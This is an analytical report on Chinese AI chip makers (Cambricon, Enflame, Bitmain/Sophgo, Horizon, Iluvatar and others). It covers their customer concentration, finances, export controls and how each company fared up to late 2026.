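A city usually buys enough computing for two or three years and then decides whether to expand, so Cambricon needed a new city almost every year. Nanjing provided 82% of its cluster revenue in 2020, and Kunshan provided 99% in 2021. In the first nine months of 2022, the cluster business brought in only RMB 11.9 million, but Nanjing ordered again that November, for RMB 500.8 million.

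The exchange questioned Cambricon about the Kunshan project because it went so fast. Cambricon signed the contract on 13 December 2021, received the acceptance certificate on 16 December and booked RMB 450.4 million, 62% of the year's revenue. Cambricon explained in its *关于公司2021年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函回复公告* (2022) that talks had begun in August and that it had lined up suppliers before signing. It added that customers of this kind set budgets early in the year and accept deliveries at the end. About a quarter of the revenue was for servers, software and other equipment that Cambricon had bought from other companies.

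Cambricon found it harder to collect cash than to replace the lost customer's revenue. By May 2022 Kunshan had paid RMB 150 million of the RMB 483.5 million due, and the rest depended on local government funds that had not arrived. By September 2022 customers owed Cambricon RMB 591 million, more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

Sinolink also saw a risk that selling clusters would put Cambricon in competition with Inspur, Lenovo and Sugon, the server makers it wanted as customers for its cards. Inspur still became the largest buyer of Cambricon's cloud products in 2021.

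Cloud sales became less concentrated. The largest customer's share fell from 81% in 2019 to 41% in 2020, 39% in 2021 and 32% in the first nine months of 2022. But the largest customer was different each time, and cloud revenue barely changed for three years before growing in 2022. Baidu was among the five largest buyers in 2020, spending RMB 6.4 million, but not in 2021. Alibaba Cloud joined the top five in 2022, spending RMB 34.2 million.

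Cambricon's sales of the MLU220 edge chip also depended on one large customer, as its earlier sales had on Huawei, though on a smaller scale. A maker of connected devices, which Cambricon did not name, bought RMB 5.3 million of edge products in 2020 and RMB 130.7 million in 2021. The 2021 purchases made up 75% of Cambricon's edge revenue that year, when it shipped nearly a million of the chips. In the first nine months of 2022, the customer bought only RMB 31.6 million, which was 90% of Cambricon's much smaller edge revenue for the period.

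Cambricon also cut the average price of its edge products by 42% in 2021 to keep large customers. The average cost fell by only 34%, and the gross margin dropped by 7.7 percentage points. The margin fell further in 2022, to 30%, as supply costs rose.

### The 2019 loss and the listing

Cambricon lost RMB 1.18 billion in 2019, including RMB 944 million in share-based pay, the expense a company records when employees get shares for less than outside investors have paid. Nearly all of that expense came from two grants, in September and December. Share-based pay dilutes existing shareholders but uses no cash. Research and development cost RMB 543 million, or 122% of revenue.

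Those two items add up to more than the loss because Cambricon also made a gross profit. In millions of yuan:

302.7 (gross profit) − 674.3 (operating expenses, including research) − 943.8 (share-based pay) = −1,315.4

Cambricon lost RMB 1,179 million in 2019. Without share-based pay and other non-recurring items, the loss would have been RMB 377 million, compared with RMB 172 million in 2018. Cambricon's ordinary business was therefore losing money even when Huawei's payments were at their highest, so Huawei's departure can't be the main reason for the losses. Cambricon survived because it had already raised enough money from investors. At the end of 2019 it had RMB 4.28 billion in cash and bank investment products, eleven times that year's loss before non-recurring items.

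Cambricon called HiSilicon "Company A" in its March 2020 listing application, citing a confidentiality clause. The exchange challenged this because Cambricon's website had advertised that the Kirin 980 used the 1H. The listing committee approved the application in June and trading began on 20 July. Cambricon sold 40.1 million shares at RMB 64.39 each, raising RMB 2.58 billion.

Sinolink recommended Cambricon's shares and forecast a profit in 2023, assuming that cloud and edge sales would grow by 80–100% a year. Revenue grew, but research spending grew faster, reaching RMB 1.14 billion in 2021, when the net loss was RMB 825 million. In December 2022 Cambricon estimated that it needed annual revenue of about RMB 3.5–3.6 billion to break even, roughly five times its 2021 revenue.

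Cambricon passed that level without acquiring a broad customer base. Its *2025年年度报告* (2026) records a profit of RMB 2.06 billion on revenue of RMB 6.50 billion. Five customers still supplied 89% of revenue that year, according to figures compiled by 云天励飞 (2026), another listed Chinese AI chip company. In 2019 the five largest had supplied 95%. A chip company can evidently make money while relying on a few big customers if they buy enough.

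### Enflame and Tencent

Tencent, the internet company behind WeChat, is both Enflame's main customer and its largest single shareholder. It led an early funding round in August 2018 and began working with Enflame on its chips the next year. By June 2026 it owned about 20% of Enflame, while the two founders jointly held 28% (Huang, 2026, *Tencent-Backed AI Chipmaker Enflame Gets Shanghai Bourse’s Go-Ahead for USD888 Million IPO*). The sales figures below are from Enflame's prospectus, as quoted in 财经网's *燧原科技科创板IPO将上会* (2026), and include both direct sales to Tencent and related sales under an arrangement called AVAP.

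| RMB million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to Tencent | 100 | 273 | 829 |
| Sales to everyone else | 201 | 449 | 161 |
| Tencent's share | 33.3% | 37.8% | 83.8% |

Tencent's share of Enflame's revenue jumped in 2025 because Tencent tripled its purchases and Enflame's sales to everyone else fell by 64%. Those other sales were mainly to cluster projects, the same irregular business that Cambricon had relied on. According to 云天励飞, Chinese securities regulators consider a company heavily dependent on a customer that provides more than half its revenue. Enflame passed that threshold in 2025. Cambricon would have passed it in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and stayed below it in 2019 only because the Hengqin project was split between two buyers.

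Tencent has given Enflame much of what a new chip company lacks. The two companies have tuned models and software on Tencent's workloads, so Enflame can find faults in real use and pay for the porting work with Tencent's orders. Zhang Dongwei (2026) writes in *除了腾讯，还有谁愿意为燧原科技买单？* that Tencent has used Enflame's chips widely since the second generation, for online meetings, games and advertising recommendations. Enflame also told investors that Tencent wanted far more cards than Enflame could supply. Large orders lower the cost of each chip, and a demanding customer's approval can reassure other buyers.

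The danger grows when the customer can set the price or do without the product. Enflame's gross margin on its cards and modules fell from 40.8% to 32.7% in 2025. Zhang blames a loss of bargaining power, and The Next Web's *Tencent-backed Enflame wins approval for an $888m IPO* also reports that the relationship with Tencent pushes prices down. Tencent's stake gives it a reason to keep Enflame in business, but only a weak reason to pay more. If Enflame cuts its price by RMB 100, Tencent saves RMB 100 as a customer and bears only about RMB 20 of the lost profit as a shareholder.

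A change in Tencent's plans could also leave Enflame with unsold goods. Enflame held RMB 863 million of inventory at the end of 2025, close to a year's revenue, according to 华尔街见闻's *燧原科技IPO注册生效，腾讯为第一大股东* (2026). Some of that was probably for orders already on the way, since Enflame expected revenue of more than RMB 1 billion in the first half of 2026.

Enflame would be safer with a second large customer, but there are few candidates. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei all have their own AI chips, so Zhang thinks the remaining candidates are smaller internet companies, such as Meituan and Kuaishou, and state-backed computing centres. A mid-sized company would also have to adapt its software to Enflame's chips without Tencent's engineering resources. Enflame's founder, Zhao Lidong, said its fourth-generation chips had passed compatibility tests at three potential internet customers. Zhao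 expected small deliveries in 2026 and large ones in 2027.

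## Which companies failed, changed business or survived

Cambricon survived after it stopped depending on Huawei, but people choosing examples in 2026 tend to pick companies that did well. A list made before the outcomes were known gives a fairer sample. Synced's *A Look at China's Growing Semiconductor Industry*, published in April 2019, named seven startups in the field, alongside Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Hikvision.

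| Company | Outcome by late 2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Bitmain | Changed business | Split off its AI unit, now called Sophgo, and went back to mining machines |
| Cambricon | Listed | Shanghai, July 2020 |
| Horizon | Listed, after narrowing its business | Hong Kong, October 2024, as a supplier to carmakers |
| Kneron | Still operating | Launched a data-centre product in January 2026 |
| NextVPU | Unknown | Raised RMB 300 million in March 2020 |
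| Eeasy Tech | Sold | Black Sesame bought 60%, completed July 2026 |
| DeePhi | Sold | Xilinx, 2018 |
| Enflame (added) | Listed | Shanghai, September 2026 |
| Iluvatar (added) | Listed, after changing direction | Hong Kong, January 2026 |

Of the seven companies on Synced's list, two went public, two were sold, one gave up AI chips, one is still operating and one is unaccounted for. None is known to have closed. This count leaves out Enflame and Iluvatar, which weren't on the list. They are well known today partly because they survived, so including them would make survival look more likely than it was.

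That record is better than expected from the talk of a shakeout, but the list favored stronger startups. Synced gave a recent funding round for every startup on it except DeePhi, which Xilinx had already bought. Startups that never raised much money could close without press coverage, so the true failure rate was probably higher.

### Bitmain runs short of mining money

Bitmain paid for its AI chips largely out of its mining business, so the AI unit depended on cryptocurrency prices. Wang (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Bitmain*, an investigation for the Chinese outlet LatePost, described how co-founder Wu Jihan put company money into Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split from bitcoin in 2017, while his co-founder Zhan Ketuan spent it on AI chips. By 2018 Bitmain held nearly $900 million in digital currencies, mostly Bitcoin Cash. Their value then fell sharply, as did income from mining machines.

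Bitmain applied to list in Hong Kong in September 2018, but the cryptocurrency Bitcoin Cash split before the exchange could hold a hearing, and Bitmain's cash got even tighter. Wu, one of its joint chief executives, proposed layoffs, which the other, Zhan, opposed. In December, after a night of negotiation, both agreed to step down. Their successor cut teams in Beijing, Shanghai, Singapore and Taiwan by more than half and closed the research centre in Israel. The listing application expired in March 2019, according to TechNode reporter Jao.

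The truce lasted less than a year. Bitmain had been releasing four to six mining machines a year, but under the new chief executive it went six months without releasing one. Zhan rejoined technical discussions, then started reorganising the company and planned to replace the finance chief, an old classmate of Wu's. In October 2019, while Zhan was in Shenzhen for a company event, Wu made himself Bitmain's legal representative and dismissed Zhan from every post. Zhan still held 36% of the shares and, through special voting rights, 59.6% of the votes. Wu sent the notices for a November shareholders' meeting by sea mail to the Cayman Islands, then abolished those rights at the meeting, which Zhan did not attend.

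Large layoffs followed in January 2020. Caixin's *Cryptomining Giant’s Choice of New AI Head Signals Strategy Shift* (2020) reported that more than 300 of Bitmain's 1,500 employees worked in the AI unit and that about half of them would be affected. Wang later put the cut at nearly two-thirds of the AI team and 35% of the whole company. Wang's figure for the AI team is probably closer, because Caixin was reporting planned layoffs and Wang was describing the result. It would mean about 200 people left the AI unit.

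Bitmain blamed its job losses on the coming bitcoin "halving", a scheduled cut in the number of new coins that miners earn. In *Bitmain's Ousted Chairman Says Firm's Job Losses Are Like 'Committing Suicide'* (Lv, 2020), a former employee said instead that Wu was removing opponents and that Bitmain could easily afford its annual payroll of $70 million. Both explanations may be right, since the AI unit was Zhan's project and depended on mining income. Bitmain kept a smaller AI business, whose customers included Baidu and the city government of Fuzhou. The business's new head told Caixin that it would focus on products it could sell in large numbers.

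Wu also blamed Zhan for the cash shortage. He claimed that chips on 16-, 12- and 10-nanometre processes had failed four times at tape-out in 2017 and 2018, and that Bitmain had spent $1.5 billion on this AI work. A senior employee in the chip department told Wang that the figure was several times too high. The employee said that $1.5 billion would buy half a year's capacity on a TSMC production line, and that a failed tape-out doesn't mean all the money is lost.

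The employee's version is more believable. Even at the highest cost estimates from 2018, about $200 million for a 12-nanometre chip and its masks, writing off four chips completely would have cost about $800 million. Bitmain could have lost more if it had ordered wafers in volume before finding the faults. It is unclear which chips Wu meant, because the AI chips that Bitmain is known to have launched in those two years used an older 28-nanometre process. The total may include mining chips, or AI chips that were never released. Wu admitted to losing $800 million on Bitcoin Cash, so even by his own figures, AI did not account for all the losses.

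Zhan challenged his removal before the local government in Beijing and won twice, in January and April 2020. He got back into the headquarters in June, and the AI and chip teams gradually rejoined him, while sales, finance and the mining-machine engineers stayed with Wu. Wu stepped down in January 2021. Peddie argues that the feud unsettled management at a critical time for the AI chips, and the loss of two-thirds of the team makes that hard to dispute.

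Canaan, another maker of mining machines, kept its AI chip unit longer, before giving it up in 2025. By the company's account, the unit then made up about 15% of operating costs and had brought in only $0.9 million. Mining profits had evidently kept the unit running for years without enough customers.

### Sophgo loses its foundry

Bitmain's AI chip unit, which Wu had cut back heavily, survived as a separate company, Sophgo. *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei* (Sun, 2024) dates the company to 2020, although Peddie gives 2019. Zhan owns about 22% of it. Sophgo released the BM1684X, which nearly doubled the BM1684's peak performance to 32 TOPS (INT8) on the same 12-nanometre process, and by 2024 it had a newer AI chip, the BM1690. TSMC made Sophgo's products, and the hardware makers Radxa and Firefly sold small computers built around the BM1684X.

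On 11 October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for one customer had ended up with Huawei, which US rules barred TSMC from supplying. A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC had stopped shipments to the customer and alerted the US and Taiwanese governments (Fortune, 2024). Reuters then identified the customer as Sophgo. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips identical to one found in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). How the chip reached Huawei remained unclear.

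Sophgo denied any "direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. The US government still put Sophgo on its Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on 16 January 2025 and covered 16 companies, several with Sophgo or Sophon in their names. Peddie incorrectly dates the listing to December 2024.

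The bureau's grounds were that the companies had contributed to advanced chips that helped China develop weapons and surveillance systems, that they supplied Chinese public security agencies, and that they posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". A risk of diversion is a weaker charge than having supplied Huawei, so the notice doesn't establish whether Sophgo's denial is true. Government demand for surveillance cameras had been one of the main reasons to invest in these startups in 2018.

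The listing requires a licence for everything covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. It also covers certain goods made outside the United States, so it can apply to a Taiwanese foundry. Separately, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced closer reporting on newer chip customers who might pass products on. According to Peddie, Sophgo's existing chips were still on sale, but TSMC could not start new wafers for it. Bitmain was among TSMC's top Chinese clients as recently as June 2025, so TSMC's break with Sophgo affected the AI business but not the mining business.

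### Sales, and a move into cars

DeePhi had the simplest exit. It worked on neural networks for FPGAs, and the FPGA maker Xilinx bought it, so the startup never had to build a large chip business of its own.

Eeasy Tech took much longer to reach a sale. It is very probably the "Easytech" on Synced's list, since it announced funding at about the same time. China Daily's *Tangjiawan AI startup Eeasy Tech backed up by Intel* (2019) described a company of more than 100 people in Zhuhai that expected to start mass production that year. It was designing complete chips for cameras, cars and other devices, with AI circuits as one part. On the last day of 2025, the car-chip company Black Sesame agreed to buy control, according to its announcement, *Major Transaction Acquisition of 60% Equity Interest in the Target Company* (2025). Bamboo Works reported a price of RMB 478 million for 60%, which valued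 the whole company at roughly RMB 800 million. It also reported an earlier loss at Eeasy of about RMB 88 million.

Eeasy has promised its new owner, Black Sesame, at least RMB 1.2 billion in revenue over 2026–2028, including RMB 300 million in the first year, according to Monika in *Black Sesame Technologies completes Eeasy Tech acquisition to strengthen edge AI portfolio*. The sale looks more like consolidation than a rescue, though the price was modest for a company nearly ten years old.

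Horizon survived by narrowing its business. In early 2019 its founder, Yu Kai, wanted it to become the "Intel of edge computing", supplying both cars and connected devices. In its 2024 listing application, Horizon described itself as a supplier of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems for passenger cars. Carmakers' funds were among its backers, so some investors were also potential customers, as Tencent was for Enflame. Cars were also a more open market for edge chips than phones, because the big phone companies already made their own chips.

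Kneron has gone the other way, from edge chips towards data centres. In a press release, Kneron (2026) announced a rack of inference hardware that it said used 60% less power than Nvidia H100 servers for the same performance. This is another company comparison that outsiders can't easily check. EqualOcean reported that NextVPU announced RMB 300 million of new funding in March 2020 and planned to hire more engineers. NextVPU's later history is unclear.

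### Iluvatar without its founder

Iluvatar lost its founder but still reached the stock market. In 2019, before its first GPU, it launched a smaller chip for inference in edge equipment. Wallstreetcn's *After the founder's departure, two leadership changes, and fluctuating strategies* (2026) reports that the founder, Li Yunpeng, left the management less than a year after that launch, which suggests about 2020. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks $475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025) gives 2021, but it gets the year of the listing wrong, so the earlier date is more likely.

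Diao Shijing, a former official at China's industry ministry, led Iluvatar for the next two years, and Wallstreetcn credits him with turning the company towards general-purpose GPUs. He may deserve only part of the credit, because Iluvatar launched its first GPU in 2021 and a chip of that size takes so long to design that work had probably begun under Li. Diao left in 2022 and was replaced by Gai Lujiang, an investors' representative with a background in finance.

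Investors valued Iluvatar at RMB 12 billion in its last private round, while Moore Threads and MetaX, two younger Chinese GPU makers, were each worth more than RMB 20 billion before listing. Wallstreetcn attributes the gap to Iluvatar's changes in leadership and strategy.

### The survivors' results in late 2026

| Company | Period | Revenue (RMB) | Net result (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | January–September 2026 | 9.53 billion | Profit of 3.72 billion |
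| Enflame | January–September 2026, forecast | 2.3–3.0 billion | Loss of 0.70–0.86 billion |
| Iluvatar | 2025 | 1.03 billion | Loss of 1.00 billion |

Cambricon made its first annual profit in 2025, after losing RMB 456 million in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, its profit was RMB 1.40 billion on revenue of RMB 3.53 billion, both quarterly records since its listing. It spent almost RMB 1.2 billion on research in 2025, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit*. That was barely more than in 2021, when revenue was a ninth as large. Cambricon therefore became profitable by selling far more chips while spending about the same on research.

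Cambricon's balance sheet looks less comfortable. 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*, reported inventory of RMB 11.67 billion at the end of September, more than the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Cash had fallen to RMB 555 million, and operating cash flow was slightly negative for the quarter. A large inventory makes sense for a company that can't count on its suppliers, but AI chips lose value quickly if demand slows. The share price fell 37% from its late-June high to 23 October.

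Cambricon has set a revenue target of at least RMB 100 billion for 2026–2028. After the first nine months, it still needed about RMB 90 billion over the remaining nine quarters, an average of about RMB 10 billion a quarter, which is nearly three times its quarterly record.

Enflame raised RMB 6.12 billion by selling shares at a price that valued the company at RMB 61.2 billion. Reuters reported that Enflame expected to break even in 2026 or 2027. Its forecast loss for the first nine months of 2026 was slightly smaller than a year earlier, although revenue had grown at least fourfold.

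Iluvatar CoreX's revenue rose from RMB 189 million in 2022 to RMB 1,034 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, but its loss widened every year, from RMB 554 million to RMB 1,004 million. On the company's own adjusted measure, the 2025 loss was RMB 438 million, about a third less than in 2024. Some of the growth came from discounts. In the first half of 2025, Iluvatar cut the average price of its training products by nearly a quarter and lowered the price of older inference cards to clear stock. The gross margin on inference products fell by more than 20 percentage points, to 32%.

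### Why sales took off

Outside money kept these companies in business long enough to benefit. Iluvatar lost RMB 3.27 billion between 2022 and 2025, but the rise in its equity suggests that investors put in roughly RMB 2 billion during 2025. Cambricon relied on money from its 2020 listing and earlier funding. Raising money on the stock market later became easier. TrendForce's *China’s largest STAR Market IPO of 2025, Moore Threads, Goes Public* (2025) reported that Moore Threads passed its STAR Market review in 88 days. The company set out to raise RMB 8 billion. TMTPost's *China's GPU Chip Startups Moore Threads and MetaX Tech File for IPOs* (2025) described the young GPU makers as heavily dependent on government support and patient capital. But Iluvatar and Enflame listed only in 2026, after their sales had begun to climb, so money from those listings can't have started the growth.

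Demand from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fits the timing better. Cambricon's revenue rose from RMB 721 million in 2021 to roughly RMB 1.2 billion in 2024, then more than quintupled in 2025. Iluvatar's revenue nearly doubled that year, and revenue from its inference products more than tripled. Such different companies are unlikely to have fixed their products or management in the same year. A surge in the use of AI models would raise sales for all of them, and Iluvatar says it has adapted its software to dozens of large models.

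Without US export controls, strong demand would have sent most Chinese buyers to Nvidia, the dominant supplier. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, and it later tightened the rules. The controls explain why so much of the later demand went to Chinese suppliers, and Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) also cites strong demand for homegrown chips. The controls alone can't explain the timing of Cambricon's growth, since its sales took off more than two years after the first restrictions.

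The controls also hurt the Chinese AI chip companies they helped, because a company gained from them only if it could still get chips made. The United States put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, and Sophgo lost TSMC as its manufacturer. The AI-generated summary on Caixin's page also lists an interruption to Iluvatar's chip packaging from late 2024 and doubts about the company's access to American design software, though the summary's dates need checking.

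Better products must have helped, because customers can't run large models on chips that don't work. Iluvatar says its newest software makes moving code to its chips more than 80% more efficient, which would reduce the work of switching that had protected Nvidia. But the performance gap remained wide. Wallstreetcn compared a new inference card from Moore Threads with Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The Moore Threads card processed users' input at just over 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, against about 6,500 for the H100. Buyers with unrestricted access to Nvidia's current chips would have had little reason to choose the Moore Threads card, unless it was much cheaper or they wanted a domestic supplier.
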